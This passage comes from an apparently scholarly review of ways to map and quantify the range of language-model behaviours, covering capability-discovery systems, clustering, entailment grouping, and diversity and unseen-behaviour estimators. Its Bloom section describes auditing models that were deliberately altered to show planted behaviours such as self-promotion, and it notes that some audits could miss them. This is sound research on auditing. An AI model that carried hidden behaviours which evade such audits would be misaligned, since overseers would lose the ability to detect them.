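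Near the end of the main run, GPT-4o still accepted about 20% of new proposals. At that rate, another 1,000 proposals would have added about 200 families, so the search was incomplete. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many families were missing, and estimating that would require other methods. Three shorter runs with different random seeds produced similar distributions of tasks, which Lu and colleagues call a stable "capability signature". But the same scientist model proposed the tasks in all three runs, so the stability could come from its tendency to propose certain kinds of task.

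The clusters also describe the tasks rather than the subject's answers. The embedded text consists of the task family's name, description, tested ability, difficulty and sample instructions, plus a note of whether the subject succeeded. Because it leaves out the answers, this map, like a grid of prompts, cannot show how varied they were.

### Blind spots in common

If the scientist never generates a kind of task, the archive will not contain it. This is a particular problem when the same model writes and answers the tasks, because gaps in its training may affect both. A model that has learned a legal rule incorrectly may write a question based on the error, answer it in the same way and mark the answer correct, so that the archive would record the error as an ability.

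The novelty filter can also have blind spots. Lu and colleagues surveyed people about validity, difficulty, correctness and surprise, but did not ask them whether a task differed from its neighbours in an interesting way, so nobody knows how well GPT-4o's novelty decisions matched people's views. A direct test would be to show people some accepted and rejected proposals next to their neighbours.

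Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models. The Claude run supports this, as it produced kinds of task that GPT-4o had not proposed. Different models can still share gaps, especially if they learned from similar data. Lu and colleagues also advise using ACD to supplement existing tests rather than replace them.

### A successor with checkable answers

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used ACD's roles and task format but restricted the tests to mathematics, where answers are easier to verify. The scientist model, o4-mini, divided the subject into 10 areas and 78 abilities, such as solving linear equations, and wrote 8,529 tasks. The same model then checked each solution and discarded tasks it marked wrong.

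People worked through 180 of the tasks and found that o4-mini had accepted 159, of which 158 were correct, and had wrongly rejected 14 good ones. A model can therefore check its own work fairly well in some areas of mathematics. But this does not guarantee variety, and Afkanpour and colleagues report that many tasks for the same ability were similar in structure or concept.

ACE is also designed to reduce the number of abilities that an evaluator has to test. It places the description of each ability on a two-dimensional map, predicts a model's score at every point from the scores measured so far, and then tests the ability that should reduce the uncertainty most. This assumes that abilities with similar descriptions have similar scores, so ACE could miss an isolated weakness. The main experiment compared two rules for choosing the next ability. One reduced uncertainty faster, but the two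 were about equally accurate. The experiment did not compare them with random choice, so it does not show how much testing ACE saves.

ACE can skip abilities on the scientist's list, but in these experiments it could not add any that were missing. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using several different models to reduce bias.

### Audits that measure their own variety

Some tools start with a behaviour that a researcher wants to study and have a model invent situations that might provoke it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool from the AI company Anthropic. One model writes the scenarios, another plays the user, and a judge scores how strongly the model being tested shows the behaviour.

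Bloom has a setting for how varied its scenarios are. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones and four altered copies of each. A second judge, which rated the whole set without knowing the setting, gave higher diversity scores when the setting was higher. But altered copies are fairly easy to notice, and a judge that notices them could still overlook a whole kind of situation that none of the scenarios covered.

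*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private information, measures variety with embeddings instead. It reports that the average cosine similarity among its 160 model-written scenarios was 0.66 within a sector and 0.39 between sectors, and presents this as evidence that the sectors are genuine themes. But the embedded text included the name of the sector, which caused some of the gap. Repeating the calculation without the names would show how much of the gap they caused.

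Bloom's results depended on which model wrote the questions and which played the user. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral and Grok 4's had more of a Democratic slant than the others. In another test, the subject was a model instructed to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. With most models playing the user, it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5 playing the user, it scored only one point higher, so an audit that relied on GPT-5 could easily have missed the behaviour.

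Planting a known behaviour like this lets researchers check whether an audit finds it. Bloom distinguished nine of ten altered models from their ordinary versions. In the tenth case, the ordinary model already promoted itself as often as the altered one. However, the researchers told Bloom which behaviour to look for. It would be a harder test for ACD if its scientist model had to find a planted behaviour without a hint.

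Combining sources is one way to depend less on a single generator. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on scenarios from Bloom, from a more exploratory Anthropic tool called Petri, and from people.

### Whether an invented test suite notices a change

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) tested whether a model-written test suite would detect seven defects planted in an airline customer-service agent. The suite was a fixed grid of 90 scenarios generated from the agent's written policy and tools. A defect counted as detected if the overall pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically reliable. The generated suite detected one of the seven defects, and a suite of 50 hand-written tasks detected none.

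Averaging over the whole suite explains part of this result. One defect removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations, which mattered in 12 of the 90 scenarios. The agent had passed eight of those before the change, so the defect itself could lower the overall pass rate by at most

$$\frac{8}{90} \approx 8.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

That is below the threshold, even if every affected scenario fails. But among the 12 relevant scenarios, the pass rate fell by 67 points. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each part of an archive separately, though he chose this analysis after seeing the first results.

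Separate scores do not help if the generator left out the relevant category. Another defect made the agent transfer customers to a human regardless of what they asked. In a retail version of the test, the generator listed no requirement about transfers, so no part of the grid covered them. The hand-written retail tasks still detected the defect, because the transfers disrupted conversations about other requests.

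The study is a small pilot that ran each scenario once per version of the agent and used the same model as agent, simulated customer and judge. Yadav suggests adding categories based on what the agent did, such as which tools it called and whether it transferred the customer, but has not tested this.

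## Grouping repeated answers into distinct behaviours

Researchers can also map a model's behaviour from ordinary answers, without a search. They send the model the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and convert the answers into a form a program can compare, usually embeddings. The program sorts the answers into groups, and the researchers read examples from each group to see what the answers in it have in common.

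This procedure does not steer the model towards unusual answers, so the share of answers in a group is an estimate of how often the model gives that kind of answer. If 20 of 100 answers recommend the same film, the true rate at which the model recommends it is probably between about 12% and 28%.

The estimate applies only to the conditions of the sample, including the exact prompt and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and call this the best case for diversity, because most commercial services default to lower temperatures or cut off unlikely tokens. Raising the temperature further is a poor way to reveal more of a model's range. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that much of the probability taken from common tokens goes to invalid continuations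 instead of rare valid ones, so some of the extra groups that appear at higher temperatures may be nonsense.

A small sample can miss fairly common kinds of answer as well as rare ones. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) considered the case where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If there are five or more kinds with these relative frequencies, a sample of ten answers will miss at least one on average.

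### Eight answers, three counts

Suppose a model answers the question "What can I do about always losing my keys?" eight times. The table groups these invented answers by exact wording, by meaning and by purpose.

| Answer | Wording | Meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a hook by the front door. | A | Hook | Give keys a fixed place |
| Put up a hook beside the front door. | B | Hook | Give keys a fixed place |
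| Hang a hook by the front door. | A | Hook | Give keys a fixed place |
| Keep a bowl for them in the hall. | C | Bowl | Give keys a fixed place |
| Attach a tracker to the key ring. | D | Tracker | Find lost keys |
| Put a tracker on your key ring. | E | Tracker | Find lost keys |
| Leave a spare set with a neighbour. | F | Neighbour's spare | Get in without them |
| Hide a spare key in the garden. | G | Hidden spare | Get in without them |
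| **Number of kinds** | **7** | **5** | **3** |

The most common kind makes up 25% of the answers when grouped by wording, 38% by meaning and 50% by purpose. Each percentage is correct for its descriptor. Someone worried about burglars will want to keep the last two answers apart, although they serve the same purpose.

Groups made from embeddings don't match any one of these columns exactly. A clustering program might separate the hooks from the bowl, or put them together because all four answers mention a place near the door. The researcher has to read the groups to find out which it did.

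### Clustering embeddings

Density-based clustering identifies crowded regions separated by emptier space. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, a common algorithm of this type, to sort publications by topic, and explains the algorithm in three steps.

1. For each item, measure the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. This is the item's core distance, $c_i$, which is small in a crowd.
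2. Replace the ordinary distance $d_{ij}$ between two items with the largest of three numbers, $\max(c_i, c_j, d_{ij})$. If a stray answer lies 0.2 from the edge of a group but has a core distance of 0.7, the new distance is 0.7, so the answer stays outside.
3. Connect all the items with the shortest possible links and cut the links from longest to shortest. Groups that hold together over a wide range of cuts become clusters.

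HDBSCAN ignores groups below a minimum size chosen by the user, and can leave items unassigned as "noise".

A *mixture model* assumes that each kind of answer produces a cloud of embeddings around a centre. It looks for the centres, spreads and sizes that make the observed embeddings most probable. Adding clouds almost always improves the fit, so researchers add a penalty. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower value is better:

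$$\text{BIC} = q \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $q$ the number of values the model has to estimate, and $L$ the probability it assigns to the data. With 750 answers and embeddings of 128 numbers, an extra cluster typically adds 129 values to estimate, so it is worth including only if it raises $\ln L$ by at least $129 \times \ln(750)/2 \approx 427$.

*Spectral* methods turn the answers into a network with links between similar ones. They then calculate the network's eigenvalues, numbers that show how close it is to splitting into separate groups. Each completely separate group contributes an eigenvalue of 0, and links between groups raise these values. If the smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.61, the jump after the third suggests three groups.

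*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes a claim that different models' metaphors about time form just two clusters. It applies all three methods to answers on 12 topics.

| Method | Clusters per topic |
|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 numbers per embedding | 22–41 |
| Mixture model, 256 numbers per embedding | 20–52 |
| Spectral | 4–23 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 |

The mixture model probably finds more clusters because it needs several round ones to cover a single long or irregular group. A reader told only that "the answers formed 30 clusters" can't tell how much of that number comes from the AI model's answers and how much from the clustering method. Agreement between the methods would also be limited evidence, since they all used embeddings and would share any fault in them.

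The settings within a single method also affect the clusters. A minimum cluster size of 15 is less than 1% of a sample of 2,150 answers, but in a sample of 100, no behaviour that makes up less than 15% of the answers can form its own cluster. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) warns that a very low minimum can break crowded regions into many tiny clusters, and adds a distance threshold to prevent this.

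Unassigned items affect frequency estimates. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) clustered units of scientific text with HDBSCAN, which at first left 62.8% of them unassigned as noise. If 60 of 100 answers are noise and the largest cluster holds 20, that behaviour's share is 20%. Dividing by only the assigned answers would wrongly give 50%. *TaxCE* (2026), a system for sorting user feedback, assigns leftover items to their nearest group, which enlarges the groups with items that didn't fit them well.

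Sometimes a model's answers don't form separate groups. Its answers about a new tax might range smoothly from mild to strong support, and any number of clusters would then be arbitrary. *Clustering without clusters* (2026) examines this problem in brain recordings, where some standard checks indicated distinct states when the change was continuous. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN is a useful comparison because it can return a single cluster or none. The study ran it with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data to see whether several clusters persisted, and the same test would work for text.

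Researchers can also check whether neighbouring clusters differ in a way a reader would recognise. *The Alien Space of Science* tested this by asking a judge model to sort items from neighbouring clusters. If the clusters represent distinct concepts, the judge should sort the items into the same groups.

### Deciding whether two answers are equivalent

A program can decide whether each pair of answers counts as the same, instead of measuring the distance between them. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) bases this decision on *entailment*. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other.

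The answers have to be compared together with the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise entailment for this comparison. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand and found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5% on two sets of questions.

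They used the groups to calculate *semantic entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

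Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested whether this measure could predict wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from models that are now old. Semantic entropy was higher for a question the model had answered wrongly than for one it had answered correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy that ignored meaning. Grouping by meaning was clearly useful for factual questions, but this result is weak evidence about whether the same groups would suit stories or advice.

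Mutual entailment can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers formed two groups and the model looked uncertain. Long answers are harder to group, because two biographies of the same person rarely entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke biographies into single claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and grouped the model's new answers to those questions.

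#### A classifier trained on human labels

Zhang and colleagues' criterion is whether a second answer would still be useful to the user. Entailment can't test this, so they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them.

On the other 100 pairs, they report an accuracy of 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix, with an F1 of 0.811 in both. If the F1 refers to equivalent pairs, an accuracy of 79% means that the classifier correctly identified about 45 equivalent pairs and 34 non-equivalent pairs. An accuracy of 71% would mean about 62 equivalent pairs and only 9 non-equivalent pairs, which would be very weak evidence that it can recognise when answers differ.

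Errors in matching pairs of answers also add up when a program counts groups. Zhang and colleagues compare each new answer with one random member of every existing group and put it in the first group that matches. Suppose a classifier wrongly matches one in ten pairs of different answers, and its errors are independent. Ten different answers would then form only about seven groups on average, because each added group gives later answers another chance to be wrongly matched. If the classifier instead wrongly separates one in ten equivalent pairs, ten equivalent answers would form more than one group 61% of the time. Both errors reduce the measured difference between varied and repetitive models.

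A classifier may also fail on text unlike its training pairs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a new classifier for mathematical solutions, and it was 89% accurate on 200 held-out examples.

### When the order of answers changes the groups

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation, so most of these programs compare a new answer with only one member of each group. Farquhar and colleagues use the first member. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the most probable one and acknowledges that this shortcut assumes equivalence is *transitive*, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

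Actual judgements often break this rule. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed their test to count two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. By this test, "1998" is equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", but the two exact dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first and represents the group, both dates join it and there is one group. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it but "5 March 1998" does not, so there are two groups.

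*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) proposes placing each new answer according to its similarity to the existing answers, so a match with a single member no longer decides its group. Comparing all pairs removes the effect of order but still requires a rule for conflicting matches. If any chain of matches is enough to form a group, the two dates are grouped together because each matches the vague answer. Chains like this also produced the one huge group among Shelar and Desell's prompts. A quick check is to shuffle the answers several times, regroup them each time, and report how much the number of groups changes.

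### Asking a judge model to sort the whole set

A judge model can also group all the answers at once, given a numbered list of them and a rule for what counts as the same. It processes every answer before setting the categories, and it puts each answer in one group. The judge still has to choose a group for an answer like "1998", and its choice may differ between runs.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model to group answers and describes the two errors the judge can make. It can split answers that mean the same thing, which makes the model being tested look less consistent than it is, or merge answers that differ, which makes that model look more consistent. The paper cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, where the most common error was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. Accuracy may differ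 for open-ended requests, where people disagree about which answers count as the same.

When the list is long, the judge may also leave out an answer or put it in two groups, so a program should check that every answer's number appears exactly once. Repeating the task with the answers in a different order shows whether the groups depend on the order.

### Answers that belong to several groups

Some answers contain more than one behaviour. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* collected 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, and 132 of them (about 18%) offered a choice of several metaphors. Putting such a response in one metaphor's group hides its other metaphors, while giving every combination its own group inflates the number of distinct behaviours.

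Splitting the responses into parts avoids both problems but changes what the percentages mean. If ten responses each list the same three metaphors, each metaphor appears in 100% of the responses but makes up only a third of the parts. A researcher could instead put responses that list several options in their own group, since a user who asks for one metaphor and gets a list has received a different kind of answer.

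A mixture model doesn't solve the problem of answers that contain two ideas. It may give such an answer a 50% chance of belonging to each of two clusters, but those percentages measure uncertainty about which one of the clusters the answer belongs to.

### What two-dimensional plots hide

Researchers often display embeddings as dots on a flat plot, which can't preserve all the distances between them. On a flat surface, at most three points can be equally far from one another. If a model gives eight equally common kinds of answer, each equally different from the others, the differences between them spread evenly over seven dimensions. A plot of any two of those dimensions shows about 29% of that variation, so groups that are well separated in the embeddings may overlap on the plot.

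Other methods, such as UMAP, try to keep close neighbours together. They can make groups easier to see, but the sizes of groups on the plot and the distances between them may be misleading. Some researchers also use UMAP to reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions before clustering, and then its settings affect the groups as well as the plot. *The Alien Space of Science* therefore varied the number of dimensions along with the HDBSCAN settings.

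### Tools for looking at the outputs directly

Reading the outputs is the most direct check on any grouping, but a long list is tiring to read and makes repetition hard to notice. Some tools colour the phrases that answers share. Others draw word trees, which show where answers with the same beginning start to differ but not where they later share wording again.

Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which draws many answers as overlapping paths through a graph of words. Where two answers use the same or a similar word in a similar place, the graph merges the two words into one point. A penalty of 1/20 for each position between the words discourages distant matches. For example, two words with a similarity of 0.8 that are eight positions apart score

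$$0.8 - \frac{8}{20} = 0.4$$

and stay separate, because the default threshold is 0.5. Common words appear larger, and a slider fades out the rare ones. The graph can contain routes that mix the start of one answer with the end of another, so GROVE draws each real answer as a continuous line and keeps the original texts available.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three studies of online workers, who acted as game designers testing prompts.

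| Task | People analysed | More accurate view | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 6 percentage points |
| Find differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

These results suggest using a graph for an overall impression and a list for details such as which name appears most often. In the end-of-study feedback, 80% of participants were positive about combining the two views, but Reif and colleagues did not test the combination. The result for a single set is also less certain because the comparison left out 18 of the 44 participants, who did not complete both versions.

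A more basic problem with the diversity task is that its "correct" answer was the set sampled at the higher temperature, and the two temperatures differed by only 0.1. A higher temperature may change the wording without producing new kinds of answer. For example, when Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus in slightly different phrasing. The graph may therefore have helped people notice variation in wording, which it displays most directly.

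GROVE works best for short answers with a similar structure. When Reif and colleagues asked for stories about Seattle at a temperature of 1, the paths diverged so much that the graph became unreadable. With outputs this varied, a researcher would have to group them by another feature, such as plot, and then read a few from each group.

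## Turning groups into a measure of range

The simplest summary of a sorted sample is the number of groups, but this doesn't show how common each group is. Suppose a third model, model C, answers the request for heating advice 100 times. It suggests lowering the thermostat in 80 answers, sealing the draughts in 10, insulating the loft in 5 and servicing the boiler in 5. Model B's answers also fell into four groups, but with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Most people would call model B's advice more varied, so a useful index has to take the shares into account.

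### Effective numbers

Shannon entropy, the formula behind semantic entropy, rises with the number of groups and with how evenly the answers spread across them. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0.708 for model C. Taking the exponential turns it into an *effective number*, the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy:

$$D_1 = e^{H} = e^{0.708} \approx 2.03$$

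For model B the effective number is 3.60.

The *inverse Simpson index* starts from the chance that two independent answers belong to the same group, which is the sum of the squared shares:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.655} \approx 1.53$$

Rare groups barely affect this index. The thermostat makes up 80% of model C's answers, so the index could not exceed $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$ even if the other 20% contained a thousand different ideas.

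All three indices belong to one family, the *Hill numbers*:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Order $q = 0$ counts the groups, and order 2 is the inverse Simpson index. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the entropy. Higher orders are less sensitive to rare groups, as *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) explains, and infinite order depends only on the most common group (for model C, $1/0.8 = 1.25$). Ecologists defined dozens of diversity measures before reaching a consensus on this family. One ecologist complained in 1971 that species diversity had become a "nonconcept", according to *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025).

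Ratios between effective numbers are meaningful, unlike ratios between entropies. If model C added four new kinds of advice with the same pattern of shares, and used them half the time, its effective number would double from 2.03 to 4.06, while its entropy would rise from 0.71 to 1.40. For this reason, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used the exponential of entropy to compare the factual claims that 27 language models made about 155 topics. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic across many prompts. The top web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, about 19% more.

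### What an effective number of two can hide

An effective number of 2.03 sounds like a model that alternates between two answers, which is not what model C does. It helps to calculate how many distinct groups a user would expect to see in $N$ independent answers:

$$E_N = \sum_i \big(1 - (1 - p_i)^N\big)$$

Each term is the chance that group $i$ appears at least once. For model C and ten answers, the terms are about 1.00, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.40, so the user would see about 2.45 kinds of advice on average. The table compares model C with two other invented models that have nearly the same entropy.

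| | Two groups of 50% | Model C | One group of 90%, fifty of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 2 | 4 | 51 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Expected groups in 10 answers | 2.00 | 2.45 | 1.99 |
| Expected groups in 100 answers | 2.00 | 3.99 | 10.07 |

If the inverse Simpson index is well below the exponential of entropy, the groups are uneven. The third model looks much like the first in ten answers, but a hundred of its answers would include about ten kinds. Reporting the largest group's share next to the effective number is enough to prevent the most likely misreading.

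### Groups that are partly alike

None of these indices considers how different the groups are. Sealing draughts and insulating a loft both keep heat in, but the formulas treat them as no more alike than any other pair. *Rao's quadratic entropy* includes a distance $d_{ij}$ between each pair of groups:

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

$Q$ is the average distance between two independent answers. If all of model C's groups are 1 apart, $Q$ is $1 - 0.655 = 0.345$. If draughts and loft are only 0.5 apart, it falls to 0.340. If every answer is treated as its own group, $Q$ is almost the same as the average distance between pairs of answers, one of the measures Kirk and colleagues used.

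*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) uses coloured shapes to illustrate two weaknesses of average distance. First, it barely rises once a set is fairly varied. For $m$ equally common and completely different kinds it equals $1 - 1/m$, so going from 50 kinds to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Second, it ignores whether features vary together. Suppose stories have a dog or a cat as the hero and a happy or sad ending, and each feature that two stories share adds 0.5 to their similarity. One model writes only happy dog stories and sad cat stories, another writes all four combinations, and each model writes its kinds equally often. The average distance is 0.5 for both models.

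The *Vendi score* separates these two models. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ answers. Dividing $K$ by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and the score treats them like shares:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The first story model has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 2, while the second has 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and scores 2.83. If answers have similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and model C scores 2.03. Setting the similarity of draughts and loft to 0.5 lowers this to 1.99, and setting it to 1, which merges the two groups, lowers it to 1.85. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill orders, so an evaluator can choose how much weight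 to give rare kinds.

Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi score is the *effective rank* of the similarity matrix. Effective rank comes from signal processing and is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, once these are scaled to add up to 1. Ordinary rank counts all independent directions equally, while effective rank gives slight ones little weight. Researchers can also calculate effective rank from the table of embeddings, but the result is different because that table's singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues above. For eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, the Vendi score is 1.65 but the effective rank of the embeddings is 1.89.

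A Vendi score depends on how similar the kinds are and how evenly they occur, so it is not strictly a count of kinds. Two equally common kinds with a similarity of 0.6 have eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, as do two completely different kinds with shares of 80% and 20%. Both sets score 1.65, so the score alone can't be used to tell partial similarity from imbalance. The score also requires a similarity function that never produces negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity qualifies, but yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model may not. If the judge matches "1998" to two exact dates but doesn't match the dates to each other, one eigenvalue is about −0.14 and the score is undefined.

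### What a benchmark of 21 measures found

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 embedding-based measures detect three components of diversity. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly items are spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another. For each component, the researchers built series of five datasets in which only that component increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Every dataset had 10,000 items, either artificial points in clusters or sentences from Wikipedia articles on known topics.

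No measure responded to only one component, even if it tracked that component closely. A higher score therefore does not show whether a model gave more kinds of answer, spread its answers more evenly, or gave kinds that differed more from each other.

Six measures ranked the artificial datasets almost perfectly for all three components, but none did so on real sentences. *Graph entropy* did best on real sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means a perfect ranking. It turns each item's distances to all the others into shares, calculates their entropy and adds up the results. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did about half as well on real sentences as on artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. It may have done worse partly because it tends to level off, so small amounts of noise can change the ranking.

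Disparity was the hardest component to detect. The recommended measure for it in the benchmark is the total length of the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Its correlation with disparity averaged only 0.70 across three embedding models. Correlations also depended on the embedding model. For graph entropy, the correlation with disparity was 0.80 using one model and 0.50 using another.

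For variety, Su and colleagues recommend the same shortest network or the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. The average is a poor choice for repeated answers to one prompt, because it is 0 whenever a model gives every answer at least twice word for word, whether there are two kinds of answer or twenty. The benchmark's large collections of sentences don't test this situation.

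The benchmark also scores only the ranking, not whether a difference between two scores is large enough to matter. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) give an example with 1,000 lines of text in *emb-diversity*, a software tool that grew out of the same project. As they mixed text from three other sources into the news text, the Vendi score rose from 90 to 203. Graph entropy rose from 6,898.4 to 6,902.2, out of a possible 6,906.8, and dipped slightly along the way. Graph entropy may rank datasets well, but few readers could interpret a rise of 3.8.

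### Variety within models and between them

When several models answer the same prompt, the pooled answers can be varied because each model is varied or because the models differ from one another. Effective numbers separate the two. If $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the models, and $H_{\text{pool}}$ the entropy of all their answers together, then

$$\underbrace{e^{H_{\text{pool}}}}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{e^{\bar{H}}}_{\text{within}} \times \underbrace{e^{H_{\text{pool}} - \bar{H}}}_{\text{between}}$$

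With equal samples from each model, the last factor runs from 1, when all the models have the same shares, to the number of models, when no two have a group in common. If four models each repeat a different answer, the pooled effective number is $1 \times 4 = 4$. If they each spread their answers evenly over the same four kinds, it is also 4, but as $4 \times 1$. A user with access to only one of the models would get a single answer in the first case and all four kinds in the second.

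Suppose model D is like model C but recommends sealing the draughts 80% of the time and the thermostat 10%. Pooling the two gives shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and an effective number of 2.77, which is $2.03 \times 1.36$. Both models have the same four groups, so comparing only the number of groups would show no difference between them.

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports entropies for the grammatical constructions in news articles. Converted to effective numbers, individual models had between 25.1 and 26.7 constructions, their pooled text had 26.2, and human text had 28.3. The between-model factor was therefore at most about 1.05, so pooling the models hardly widened the range. The pooled value can be lower than that of the most varied model because pooling also adds less varied models, but it can never be lower than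 the within-model average.

### Behaviours missing from the sample

All the figures so far use the sample's shares as estimates of the model's true shares. But small samples often miss rare behaviours, which makes a model look less varied than it is. A behaviour with probability 0.001 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 outputs, and raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,000 outputs.

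Counts of rare groups give some information about what is missing. Suppose an evaluator had collected only 20 answers from model C, with counts of 16, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are the same as before, but two groups now rest on a single answer each. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next answer will be of a new kind is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $f_1$ is the number of groups seen exactly once. Each of those answers would have been new to someone who had seen only the others, so their share of the sample indicates how often new kinds still turn up. For 20 answers the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. For the original 100 answers, with counts of 80, 10, 5 and 5, it is 0.

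Something may still be missing when the estimate is 0. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of $1/n$ on the estimate's mean squared error, which holds whatever the true shares are. With 100 answers, the typical error could therefore be as large as 0.1. For testing before release, an upper limit is more useful than a single estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability of an unseen kind of failure, and this limit stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

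*Chao1* estimates how many kinds exist in total. If $S$ is the number of groups seen and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice, then

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the 20 answers, this gives $4 + 2^2/2 = 6$. A bias-corrected variant, which also works when $f_2$ is 0, replaces the last term with $f_1(f_1 - 1)/(2(f_2 + 1))$ and gives 4.5. The formula does not assume any particular pattern of shares, but it estimates a minimum, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains in a study of musical vocabularies. The estimate would be about right if the rare kinds were all equally common. If their probabilities vary, the rarest ones add too little to $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the true number is higher than the estimate.

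Chao1 gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds, but it is poorly suited to predicting how many new kinds the next 100 answers will contain, since many of the missing kinds may be too rare to appear by then. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) finds that Chao1 overestimates the number when used this way. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) instead uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many theorems a model would mention if researchers kept asking.

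#### Comparing samples of different sizes

A larger sample tends to contain more groups, so comparing model C's 100 answers with another model's 20 would be unfair. *Rarefaction* calculates how many groups a random part of the larger sample would contain. For $m$ answers drawn from $n$, with $x_i$ answers in group $i$, the expected number is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{n - x_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}\right]$$

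Model C's 100 answers fall into four groups, but a draw of 20 of them contains 3.27 groups on average. A second model whose 20 answers fell into four groups would therefore look slightly more varied than model C.

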